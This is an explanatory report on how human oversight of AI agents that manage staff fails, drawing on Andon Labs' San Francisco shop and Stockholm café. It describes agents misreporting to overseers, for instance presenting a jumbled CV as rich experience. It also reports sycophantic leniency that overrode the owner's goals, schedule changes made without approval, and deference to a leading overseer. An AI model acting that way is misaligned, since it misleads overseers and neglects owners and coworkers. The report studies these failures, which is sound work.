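# Human oversight of AI agents that manage people: how it fails and what reduces the failures

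## AI agents as managers, and the people who oversee them

Human oversight of AI managers means having people watch, correct and if necessary stop an AI system that directs the work of other people. Direct evidence about it is recent and limited. In 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, put AI systems in charge of a shop and a café with human staff, and most observations of this oversight in daily use come from those two businesses. The rest has to be inferred from tests of AI agents on other tasks, experiments on people who check a machine's output, and the law on automated decisions about workers.

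### What an AI agent is

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so by itself it can draft a shift rota but cannot send it to anyone. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. It takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes agents as large language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

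In each pass of the loop, ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, sends the model a text that contains its goal, a list of the tools it may use and a record of recent events. The model replies with a request, for instance to message a worker or to order candles. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for its next request.

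A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Months of messages, invoices and rotas do not fit, so the scaffold keeps notes and files outside the window and gives the model a way to search them. A rule that the agent wrote in April affects a decision in June only if something brings the rule back into the window. The scaffold also supplies the clock and the permissions, such as how much the agent can spend and whether it can message a worker at midnight. Much of what limits an agent is therefore plain code, which a person can read and change, but nobody can look up in advance how the model will answer a worker who asks for Friday off.

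An AI manager is an AI agent that assigns, schedules, pays, evaluates or disciplines human workers. Software did some of these jobs long before language models could. Using software to direct, monitor or evaluate workers, with or without an AI agent, is called algorithmic management. In its older forms, a fixed program scores or allocates work. A ride-hailing app offers a trip to a nearby driver, or a warehouse system counts the items each picker handles in an hour and flags anyone under the target. Such programs can treat workers badly. The warehouse target, for example, makes no allowance for a blocked aisle or a bad back. But a fixed program applies the same rule every time, so an overseer who knows the rule knows roughly where to look for problems.

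An AI manager works from a broad goal and ordinary conversation, so it can take a worker's bad back into account. It can also draw up a rule, grant exceptions in a chat and apply the rule differently to the next worker. An auditor won't find that mistake in any line of code, so whoever oversees the AI manager has to watch what it does in each case.

### Overseer, AI manager and worker

An AI manager gives instructions to workers. A human overseer is responsible for monitoring the AI manager and can correct or stop it, but much of what the overseer learns about the workplace may come through the AI manager itself.

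Workers often see an error first. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Kaia Rivera, who works at the San Francisco shop, told the New York Times she has to "boss the boss" more than usual because the agent forgets things. This helps the business, but it is not oversight in the sense used here, because she can point out a mistake to the agent but it is still her boss.

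Overseers work in two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts, and a person monitors it and can intervene. Approval takes someone's time at every decision and slows the business down. Monitoring takes less time, but a worker may already have lost a shift by the time anyone reads the log.

One workplace can use both prior approval and later review. At the San Francisco shop, people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the agent's recommendation to dismiss a worker, which the lab made public in August 2026, while researchers evaluated the agent's everyday messages to staff after they were sent. The approval step covers only what the agent proposes, so an omission doesn't trigger it. The same agent had the shop ready for opening day but had not scheduled anyone to work there, according to SFist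 (2026). To catch an omission, the overseer needs an independent idea of what should have happened, or the agent has to escalate the problem, meaning pass it to a person with more authority instead of settling it itself.

### Andon Market and Andon Café

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded Andon Labs in 2023 and began with vending machines run by AI agents. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs judged its agents "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves." The agents handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning, and they made no meaningful profit even though the team stepped in regularly. The founders then chose a harder test. They expect AI-run businesses to arrive regardless, and they told Observer, in *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), that they wanted to measure what such agents can and cannot handle.

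**Andon Market** is a shop at 2102 Union Street in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, set aside $100,000 and told an AI agent named Luna to run the store at a profit. The shop opened in the first half of April 2026. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) gives the date as April 1. Luna had internet access and a corporate card. It posted job listings, held about 20 interviews by Google Meet with the camera off, and hired two people. By August the shop had three employees. Luna instructs them through Slack, a workplace messaging service, and can check on the shop through security cameras. The business magazine *Success* describes this camera access as surveillance of the staff.

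Andon Labs, not the agent, formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's assurance that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". When Luna cancels a shift, people at the lab sort out the worker's pay, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. These protections are good for the staff, but they limit what the experiment can reveal because they partly prevent the worst harm an AI manager could do to a worker's income.

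How much the agent does alone is less clear. The company wrote in its launch post that it gave the shop to an AI "to do whatever it wanted with it", as quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post under Luna's name, claims that most daily decisions happen without human input and that the agent takes problems such as broken tools to "the Board", apparently its name for the people at Andon Labs. An agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence, and the shop's management logs, seen by TIME, show that a member of the lab's staff regularly steered Luna, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. News Anyway reports that an automatic monitor also continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its standing instructions and alerts the lab to breaches,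 and that staff can then intervene through Slack. These arrangements, as reported, give Luna closer supervision than most human shop managers have.

Luna's underlying model has changed at least twice. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*. It ran on Claude Fable 5 during an incident in July, which News Anyway places after the dismissal. A new model is in effect a new manager with the old manager's files, so what an overseer learned about Luna in April may no longer hold in August.

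Accounts of the money conflict as well. Mint, citing TIME, reports a bank balance of $61,186 five months after the start, which implies a drop of about $39,000. Entrepreneur reports that the shop is "down $62,000". That figure is so close to the balance TIME reported that someone probably mistook the remaining money for the loss.

**Andon Café** is at Norrbackagatan 48 in Stockholm's Vasastan district. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini, and Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* cautiously identifies the version as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mona went live on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026), and hired the staff, set the menu prices, managed the accounts and applied for food permits. Human baristas make and serve the coffee. Mona also faced a bureaucratic difficulty that the San Francisco shop did not have. Many suppliers asked for BankID, a Swedish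 digital proof of identity that an AI agent cannot hold, as the Russian daily Vedomosti explains in *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026).

The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. "Boomed" seems an overstatement, since Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* gives a somewhat later sales total of just over $5,700, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left.

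These are two small businesses with a handful of workers, and information about them comes mainly from the company that runs them. Neither has a matching business with a human manager for comparison. They can show that a certain failure happens to a real AI manager with real staff, but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

### How common AI managers are

AI agents that manage people seem to be rare, though nobody appears to have counted the workplaces that use them. Andon Labs describes Luna's dismissal of a worker as the first known case of its kind. The company has an interest in being first, but no earlier case seems to have surfaced since.

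Looser arrangements are more common. The Boston Consulting Group surveyed more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals in the United States, Canada and the European Union. Fortune (2026) reported in May that nearly a third of managers framed AI as a teammate or employee, and more than 20 per cent listed AI agents on their organisation charts. Being listed does not mean that an agent manages anyone, so the figure does not measure the number of AI managers. *Your manager might be asking AI* (Gilman, 2025) described human managers consulting AI on major personnel decisions, though a person still decides, at least formally. In a survey reported in *AI Can Work With Us But Can't Be The Boss Of Us* (Allwork.Space, 2025), only 30 per cent of employees were comfortable with the idea of an AI agent managing them.

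Some researchers see the AI manager as a goal to work towards. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "Autonomous Manager Agent" that breaks a complex goal into a graph of dependent tasks, allocates them to human and AI workers, monitors progress, adapts when conditions change and keeps stakeholders informed. The paper models the job as a partially observable stochastic game, a mathematical setting in which several players act, chance affects what follows, and no player sees the whole situation.

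"Orchestrating Human-AI Teams" lists four unsolved problems: splitting large goals into workable parts, balancing several aims while people's preferences shift, coordinating teams that have not worked together before, and building governance and compliance into the design from the start. In its tests on 20 workflows, manager agents based on GPT-5 struggled to finish the work, respect the constraints and keep the running time down all at once. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better. But those aims will still conflict, and an agent can break a constraint that protects a worker in order to finish the work or finish it faster.

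### What an overseer needs, and where oversight breaks

Research on human oversight has proposed four conditions for an overseer to be effective. The overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, the ability to judge it, and the willingness to act. Each can be missing while the others are in place. A shift supervisor may see that a dismissal is unfair and have no button to press; a company director may have every button and never open the log. (The law sets its own tests, which differ from place to place.)

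Four things must happen for an overseer to stop a bad decision before it does harm. The decision must surface, which means that a message, log entry or complaint reaches a place where the overseer could see it. The overseer must then notice it, correctly judge that the decision is wrong, and act in time.

Here is an invented example, with numbers chosen only to show the arithmetic. Suppose an AI manager makes 100 bad decisions.

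| Step | Chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded | Decisions still on the way to being stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaced | 0.5 | 50 |
| Noticed | 0.6 | 30 |
| Judged correctly | 0.8 | 24 |
| Acted on in time | 0.9 | 21.6 |

Multiplying the success rates of the four steps gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216, so the overseer stops about one bad decision in five, even though each step succeeds at least half the time. For the overseer to stop nine in ten, four equally reliable steps would each have to succeed about 97 per cent of the time.

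Each rate applies only to the decisions that made it through the previous steps. The 0.6 is the share of *surfaced* decisions that the overseer notices, not the share of all bad decisions. The rates can therefore be multiplied without assuming that the steps are independent. For the same reason, a test of one step does not measure the whole chain. A training exercise in which an overseer correctly judges eight out of ten cases measures only the 0.8, because it skips the two steps where most of the losses occur.

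Improving the weak early steps raises the total most. Raising the first step from 0.5 to 0.9 would lift the total from 0.216 to about 0.39, while a perfect last step would lift it only to 0.24. The 0.39 figure assumes that the other steps stay the same, but usually at least one of them changes too. If the lab surfaces more by sending the overseer every message the agent writes, the overseer will skim. If noticing fell from 0.6 to 0.35 as a result, the total would be about 0.23, barely above the original 0.216.

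An AI manager that makes the same mistake every week gives its overseer a new chance to stop it each time, but these chances are seldom independent. If they were, an overseer with three chances at 0.216 each would stop the mistake about half the time. But if no report lists late arrivals, for example, the overseer can't see the twentieth any more than the first.

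## How an agent loses track of time, schedules and its own rules

An AI manager can lose count of late arrivals even with a calendar and a clock-in sheet, which would make the task easy for a human manager. This happens because a language model can use only the text in front of it. Rotas, order deadlines, holidays and warnings all depend on time, so this weakness affects a large part of a manager's work.

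### How time reaches a language model

A language model cannot feel time passing the way a person waiting for a late colleague does. It computes only while producing a reply, then does nothing until the scaffold sends it more text. The model cannot distinguish a one-second gap between messages from a one-week gap unless the text includes the times. If the text gives no date, the model can only guess one from its training data, which ends months before anyone uses the model.

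Scaffolds therefore usually add a date and time to each message, but the model still has to compare the times. Suppose a worker writes at 9:40 that she will be in by 10:30, and writes again at 11:20 that she has arrived and is opening up. She is 50 minutes later than she promised, but neither message mentions it. The model has to find the promised time in the first message and subtract it from the time of the second. It can do this easily when someone asks how late she was, but here nobody has asked, and the model may answer her friendly message about opening the shop with a friendly reply, without checking whether she was late.

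An agent also runs only when something triggers it, such as a message, a camera alert or a timer in the scaffold. At 10:30 a human manager would start to wonder about the delay, but the agent isn't running because nothing has triggered it.

Something similar happened at the San Francisco shop in July. A worker told Luna to expect them half an hour late, sent no further message and opened the shop 91 minutes late, News Anyway reports. Luna logged "no issue". It is hard to tell from the outside whether Luna failed to work out the delay or worked it out and let it pass. The same is true of Luna's exchange with the worker it later recommended dismissing. That worker promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem, and the worker clocked in at 11:08, according to Mint. To catch the extra 23 minutes, Luna would have had to check again after 10:45, and something would have had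 to trigger that check.

Luna reacted very differently when a worker who was alone in the shop messaged that they were heading out. It told the worker to stop, found on the front-door camera that the shop was empty and wrote up the incident for "the Board", Mint reports. Here a message announced the problem while it was happening. (An empty, open shop is also more serious than a late start, so the comparison isn't clean.)

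Evan Ratliff, a journalist who staffed a start-up with AI agents, found them similarly passive. According to Newser, they did nothing until he messaged them. When he let them trigger one another, he couldn't get them to stop, and his joke about a company outing led to 150 messages in two hours. Waking the agents more often made them busier but gave them no sense of how long they had been working. Ratliff later added a human intern and told Scientific American that the agents had a lot of trouble supervising her. This is a rare case outside Andon Labs of AI agents managing a person, but it is little more than an anecdote because it involves one intern at an experimental company.

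An agent can detect that something hasn't happened if its scaffold makes it check. Bloomberg Law's *Meet the New AI Coworker Who Won’t Stop Snitching to Your Boss* (2026) describes Junior, an AI agent from the start-up Kuse AI. Junior sent a team reminders because nobody had scheduled a follow-up to three sales proposals sent the week before. It presumably ran on a timer or regularly checked the sales records. The reminders began arriving at 5:47 on a Monday morning, so Junior had tracked the days without considering the time of day.

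### How dates and rules drop out of view

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a shop's messages, camera reports and invoices come to 25,000 tokens a day (a made-up figure) and the context window holds 200,000 (a common size). The window is full after eight days, and each new day's text then pushes out the oldest day's.

Many scaffolds reduce this loss by having the model summarize older text, but the model writes the summary before anyone knows which details will matter. Three messages about a worker who was 20 minutes late on 9 April may become "some minor lateness, resolved". That is enough to run the shop the next day, but it omits the date, which the agent needs to apply a rule that counts late arrivals within 30 days.

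Notes and files saved outside the context window survive, but the agent searches them for a rule only if something suggests that there is one. Luna's attendance policy was in its files all along, but it had no effect until people at Andon Labs told Luna to look. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that Andon Labs counts poor memory among the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes. "Memory" here covers both text that has left the window and saved files that the agent never opens, and more storage doesn't help with the unopened files.

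A wrong note in an agent's memory can do more damage than a missing one. Newser reports that one of Ratliff's agents, Ash, would mention user testing, save the idea to its memory and later treat the testing as done. The note included the topic but not whether the testing was planned or finished. An AI manager that made the same mistake could turn a note to "consider a written warning" into a record of a warning the worker never received.

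Splitting the work among several agents can also leave some of them without information they need. Fortune describes each Andon Labs business as a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. Sub-agents usually have separate context windows, so what one learns reaches the others only if the scaffold or the lead agent passes it on. If a supplier told the communications agent about a new order deadline, the procurement agent might keep working to the old one.

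### Tests of agents over long periods

Before they opened real shops, Backlund and Petersson built *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation that tests how long an agent can keep a simple business going. The agent runs one vending machine. It orders stock, waits for deliveries, sets prices and pays a daily fee, in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Each task is easy, but doing them all consistently for months is hard. The better models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that failed because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders it had placed or fell into long loops of irrelevant activity from which it rarely recovered.

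In one failed run, the agent assumed its goods had been delivered before they arrived, and then tried to stock the machine with them. As in Ash's mistake about the user testing, the agent treated an expected event as one that had already happened.

*Vending-Bench* found no clear link between when an agent's context window filled up and when the agent went wrong. This is evidence against the simple explanation that agents fail because they run out of space, and a larger window alone would probably not have prevented the breakdowns in that simulation. The models tested are now old, and none of them had to manage a worker, so the result is weak evidence of how often today's AI managers fail.

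Anthropic and Andon Labs then had an agent called Claudius run a real shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic reports that Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes. When an employee questioned a discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all the customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. In a second phase, the shop got a newer model, a customer database and inventory tools. Revenue improved and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Because the model and the tools changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

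### Rotas, messages and orders at the two businesses

Accounts of the missing rota at Andon Market's opening disagree on the day and on what went wrong. SFist reported that nobody was scheduled for opening day. Moneywise reported that Luna forgot to schedule staff for the second day. The Next Web reported that Luna lost the rota the day after opening and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. Luna either never drew up a rota, which would be a failure of planning, or drew one up and couldn't find it, which would be a failure of memory. The result for workers was much the same either way, since they were asked to come in at no notice.

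Moneywise also reports that Luna booked a technician and an Andon Labs staff member to be at the shop early on a Sunday, when the staff member was not due to work. Luna may have overlooked the staff member's schedule, or the scaffold may have been at fault because nobody had connected the schedule to the agent.

Mona, the AI manager at the Stockholm café, does not remember barista Kajetan Grzelczak's holiday requests, according to the AFP report *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, published by Nova News. Holiday requests are hard for an agent to remember because they arrive weeks before they matter. A request that isn't entered in a calendar will probably have left the context window by the time Mona draws up the rota, so the barista has to keep track of it himself.

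Mona also messages Grzelczak at all hours of the night, and Entrepreneur reports late-night and weekend messages from Luna. This can happen even if an agent's memory is working, because the agent runs around the clock and sends a message when a task comes up. A model that sees the local time still has to take into account, each time it writes, that the recipient may be asleep. The timing matters more when the message changes someone's hours. Luna has cancelled shifts, and people at the lab then sort out the pay. But a worker who learns at seven that she isn't needed at nine may already have paid for childcare.

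Mona sometimes missed the bakery's daily deadline for the café's bread orders and at other times ordered too much, Daily Sabah reports, and Petersson blames the limited context window. That explains repeated orders well, because once the last order has dropped out of view, the agent may see no sign of it and place another. It explains the missed deadlines less well, because a fixed daily deadline fits in one line of the agent's standing instructions. More likely, nothing triggered Mona in time, or Mona was busy with other work and did not check the time.

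Staff keep Mona's stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a shelf where customers can see them. The totals don't show whether Mona placed one absurd order or several sensible ones, forgetting the earlier orders each time. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna often reordered products that were not selling. This could be a memory lapse or a failure to check the sales figures.

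Some bad orders had nothing to do with time, and at least one would have happened even if Mona had remembered every past order. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and dropped the idea only when they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

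The time problem affected customers too. In June, two doctors tried to buy two mugs at Andon Market while Luna was offline, The Next Web reports. The worker on duty could not take payment because nobody had authorised it. The purchase then took about two weeks of email, during which Luna at times did not reply. Being offline is a fault of the scaffold or the service behind it. The cause of the unanswered emails is less clear, but they are consistent with an agent that gets no alert when a conversation has gone quiet.

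### What newer models and larger windows would change

An overseer can separate these causes by rerunning the decision with one thing changed each time. For the July delay, the overseer can first check whether the model ran between the worker's promise and the arrival. If it didn't, the scaffold gave Luna no chance to react in time. The overseer can then rerun the decision with the promise and the arrival time side by side in the context window. If Luna now objects, the failure was one of memory. If it doesn't, the overseer can add a line stating that the worker came 61 minutes later than promised. If Luna objects only then, it had the times but hadn't compared them. If it still logs "no issue", the cause is its judgement or its tendency to please, and better information about time won't fix it.

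An agent with a larger context window loses fewer messages. A million-token window would hold 40 days of records from the invented shop described earlier, enough for a 30-day rule. A year of records would take about nine million tokens, so the window would still be too small for annual holiday allowances and long probation periods. Even when all the relevant messages fit, the model has to find three short ones among a million tokens and connect them.

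More capable models should be better at comparing times and at writing notes that keep the dates. The little evidence from the shop is not encouraging. When Luna logged the 91-minute delay as no issue, it was running on Claude Fable 5, a newer model than the one that had lost track of the attendance policy. One incident can't show that the newer model is no better overall. However capable a model is, it can't notice a worker's absence while it isn't running, so the scaffold has to start it.

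### Three late arrivals in 30 days

According to Mint, three unexcused late arrivals within a rolling 30-day period could lead to a formal written warning under Luna's attendance policy. In a simplified, invented example, the third such arrival makes the warning due. A worker is late without excuse on 2, 9 and 20 April and on 4 and 6 May, but the AI manager sees only the current day and the six before it.

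| Late arrival | Late arrivals in the past 30 days | Late arrivals the agent can see |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 1 | 1 |
| 9 April | 2 | 1 |
| 20 April | 3 (warning due) | 1 |
| 4 May | 3 | 1 |
| 6 May | 4 | 2 |

The warning is due on 20 April, but the agent counts only one late arrival for the worker that day. Its highest count is two, on 6 May, when the worker has actually been late four times.

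With a seven-day view, the agent in effect changes the rule to three late arrivals in a week. A worker who is late every Monday and Thursday never breaks that rule, because any seven days in a row contain exactly one Monday and one Thursday. That worker could be late 104 times in a year without a warning. A colleague who has one bad week and is late on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday gets a warning. Nobody chose to treat the two workers so differently, and the agent can't detect that it does.

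Losing dates can also harm a worker. The 30-day limit exists partly so that old lapses expire. If a summary records that someone "has been late three times" but omits the dates, the agent may issue a warning in July for late arrivals in April.

An overseer who must approve every warning has nothing to approve on 20 April, because the agent never proposes one. One who reads the day's log sees a single late arrival and a kind reply, neither of which looks wrong. Attention and good judgement don't help, because the error appears only when someone adds up entries from three different weeks. Asking the agent whether anyone has been late recently doesn't help either, because it will answer from the same seven days.

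An overdue warning or a mistake in the rota produces no error message, so it is much harder to catch than a broken tool, which normally returns one that the agent can pass on. The blog post from Andon Market under Luna's name mentions changes to employees' schedules that no human approved first.

To catch the overdue warning, the overseer needs a separate count from the clock-in records, which a few lines of ordinary code could keep. Closer monitoring of the usual kind would not catch it. In its 2025 safety report, Andon Labs said it regularly checked its vending agents by reading their Slack messages. This is a good way to find rude or dishonest messages, but a warning that the agent never wrote does not appear among them. The lab's automatic monitor at the shop compares Luna's behaviour with its standing instructions, so it does not check a rule that Luna later wrote into a handbook unless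 someone adds it.

Even that might not have been enough in Luna's case. Luna formally recorded only six of the dismissed worker's 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder. Clock-in data would have shown the other 11. But the policy counted only unexcused late arrivals, and Mint reports that Luna at first excused every one, so an accurate count of unexcused late arrivals could have stayed at zero.

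## Why an AI manager says yes to its staff

Accurate attendance records would not have helped at Andon Market as long as Luna excused every late arrival. Luna probably did so partly because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or favour whoever is talking to it, even against the facts or its assigned goal. Because an AI manager controls days off and wages, it can give staff more than the flattery a sycophantic chatbot mostly offers.

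### How training rewards agreement

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then trains it further to give answers that people like. In a common method, human raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to build a second model, called a reward model, which scores answers. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly.

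Raters mostly try to pick the more accurate answer, but they can't check everything, and an answer that agrees with you tends to look right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

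Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreeable answers into a strong habit in the model. Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over an equally good critical one 60 per cent of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. A standard training objective rewards the model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its earlier behaviour, with β setting the strength of the penalty. If the model was at first equally likely to give either answer, training that fully optimised this objective would produce odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model would give the agreeable answer 98 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, and real training stops short of this ideal result.

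In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited sycophancy.

Researchers usually measure a model's tendency to agree by testing whether it abandons a correct answer under pressure. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three models mathematical and medical questions, then disputed the answers. The models gave way in about 58 per cent of cases. Most of these changes rightly corrected a mistake, but in about 15 per cent of all cases the model switched to a wrong answer, which is the worrying result. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the rates are out of date.

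### When the speaker is a subordinate

In an ordinary chat, the model is supposed to help the person it is talking to. An AI manager is supposed to pursue the owner's goal, but it spends much of its day talking to workers. When a barista asks for Friday off, her message gives her reason but doesn't mention the colleague who might have to work alone, the customer who might find the door locked or the owner who still has to pay that day's rent. Unless the scaffold adds this information, the agent has to think of those people itself and weigh their interests against a specific, sympathetic request from someone who is waiting for a reply.

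A human manager also finds it easier to say yes, but will have to face the colleague affected on Saturday and the owner at the end of the month. The agent might not connect Saturday's complaint with the favour it granted on Friday.

If training has favoured replies that please the reader, an AI manager will tend to say yes to its workers just as it would to customers. Its authority over them shouldn't be expected to make it firmer, because authority helps a human boss refuse by reducing the fear of annoying people, and the model's agreement never came from that fear.

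In *ELEPHANT*, a study of 11 models, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots treat absent parties. They presented moral conflicts between two people from each person's side. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. On a set of questions that included accounts of clear wrongdoing by the user, the models also protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than human advisers did. The models were giving advice, with no authority over anyone and no business to run, so the study supports the point about absent parties but can't show how often an AI manager would make the same mistake.

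Andon Labs ran a closer test, in which models had to choose between the interests of staff and the business. According to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), GLM 5.2 sided with staff 63 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74 per cent of the time. LobsterBlog appears to be the work of an AI agent, so these figures need checking against the lab's own post. They are also hard to interpret without the number of scenarios. The margin of error on the 63 per cent would be about 9 points either way with 100 scenarios and about 21 points with 20.

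If the figures are right, models differ a good deal in how often they side with staff, so an owner who chooses a model also chooses a management style, perhaps without knowing it. The figures don't show which model manages better, because a model could side with staff half the time and get every case wrong. It could, for example, let one worker leave early for a film and refuse another who has a fever.

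### Leave, lateness and pay

Luna and Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, approved all 26 leave requests they received between them, according to Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese summary of Andon Labs' study. The lab published its findings on the two businesses on 14 August 2026 in a post titled "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire", News Anyway reports.

One of those approvals closed the San Francisco shop for a day. A worker asked for the next day off to attend a friend's graduation, and Luna asked the other workers to cover the shift, but nobody could. The worker then thought it better not to take the day, but Luna insisted, Huxiu reports. Luna had just learned that there was no cover, so forgetting doesn't explain the decision. Luna also overruled the worker's last message, so it wasn't simply agreeing. It may have been trying to please the worker by granting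 what they seemed to want, not only what they had just asked for. It could also have weighed the choice and judged that the graduation mattered more than a day's sales.

Accounts differ on how often this happened. Huxiu describes a single closure, while Entrepreneur refers to last-minute requests that forced the shop to shut. LobsterBlog mentions seven requests made with less than 48 hours' notice "that left the store closed". All seven may have been at short notice, with only one or some of them closing the shop.

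Workers at the San Francisco shop arrived late 27 times, and each time Luna's only response was some version of "no worries" or "no stress", according to Entrepreneur. Luna sometimes supplied the excuse itself. It told one late worker not to rush or speed, and added that the hour from ten to eleven was always quiet, "so we're not missing much", according to Mint. Without being asked, Luna had raised the owner's likely objection, that the shop could lose business, and dismissed it.

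On pay, Mona offered one barista candidate more than the candidate had asked for. Some of the baristas emailed before their first day to ask for slightly higher wages, and Mona agreed to that too, Huxiu reports. These are individual cases, not a rate, and a café with no reputation may have good reason to pay above the minimum. But the offer to the candidate is hard to justify as bargaining, because an employer who knows what someone will accept normally has no need to exceed it. (A human manager might do so to keep wages equal among staff, and nothing suggests that Mona had this in mind.)

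A worker who had forgotten her credit card asked Luna for a small sum, which Entrepreneur calls an advance on her pay and The Hustle calls a loan. Luna immediately offered to send the money through Venmo, a payment app, apparently without first checking that it could. It had no Venmo account. A careful employer who wanted to help would probably have looked for a way to pay before making the offer.

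Luna can say no. Before the shop opened, it rejected applicants, including computer science and physics students, because they lacked retail experience, News Anyway reports. It also ordered a lone worker not to leave the shop during a shift, although it offered to handle whatever the worker needed. Fortune reports that Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, refused its journalists' requests for firearms, marijuana and edible insects. Developers train models to refuse requests for weapons and drugs, and a shop with customers but no staff is an obvious emergency. A request for a day off to attend a graduation is not obviously a problem. To refuse it, the agent would have to consider the combined effect of several reasonable requests that arrive separately.

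### A jumbled CV and a missed interview

After the dismissal, Luna had a job to fill. One applicant listed more than 15 previous jobs in a single block of text and did not turn up for the first interview, but Luna was still inclined to hire him. Andon Labs gave the same situation to other models, and all 21 runs recommended hiring him, according to Huxiu. In 15 of those runs, the model took the disordered CV as a sign of extensive experience.

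Replaying a saved decision is a good method because every model gets the same facts. It shows that Luna's view was not a quirk of one model on one day. If the lab used the same seven models here as in its replay of the dismissal, each ran three times. But all 21 runs used the same case, so they are little evidence of how models would treat other applicants, even though models will very probably recommend this one.

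Comparing this applicant with a punctual one who had a tidy CV would have made the test stronger. If the models recommended the punctual applicant over this one, their standards would be low but sensible. If they recommended everyone, their advice would be worthless. A third version could replace the 15 jobs with two, to check whether the recommendation depended on experience or the models would praise any work history.

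The recommendation wasn't obviously wrong, either. People with messy CVs can be good shop assistants, and someone can miss an interview for a decent reason. But an overseer should be bothered that in 15 runs the agent presented a weakness as a strength. Someone who read only the agent's summary would think the applicant was highly experienced and have no reason to open the CV.

The AI manager also interpreted the applicant charitably in the replays, when the applicant wasn't in the conversation waiting for an answer. A tendency to please the speaker therefore can't be the whole explanation. Training on agreeable answers may give a model a general tendency to interpret people charitably, or the saved record may still have contained the applicant's friendly messages. Either explanation would be consistent with the result of 21 out of 21.

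### The same habit towards the overseer

Luna did not hire the applicant, but Huxiu reports that the researchers had to raise the matter repeatedly before it gave up the idea. Luna may have come to see the problem, or it may have favoured the applicant until someone with a different preference spoke up.

The dismissal earlier in the summer raises the same doubt. After people at Andon Labs had Luna look up its own policy, it recommended a warning and told them it was "ready to go further if you see cause I'm underweighting", Mint reports. A good deputy might write the same, but the offer also invites the overseer to name the answer. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US for* (2026) reports that a member of the lab's staff then told Luna there had already been several conversations about the lateness and asked it to "think about if this is really the right fit".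 Luna then recommended dismissal. Petersson, the lab's co-founder, acknowledged to TIME that the question was leading.

The staff member gave Luna a new fact and a hint at the same time. The fact alone could justify a harsher recommendation, because a policy of escalating steps allows dismissal only after earlier steps have failed. The lab could separate the two effects by rerunning the exchange once with only the fact and once with only the hint. If Luna recommended dismissal after the hint alone, it was following its overseer. Andon Labs calls the dismissal "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act", as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

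*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports that in simulated conversations, AI agents with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests. An AI manager ranks above its workers but below its overseer, so this finding suggests that it would resist the overseer least. But simulated conversations differ from running a shop with a payroll, and Luna hardly resisted its workers either.

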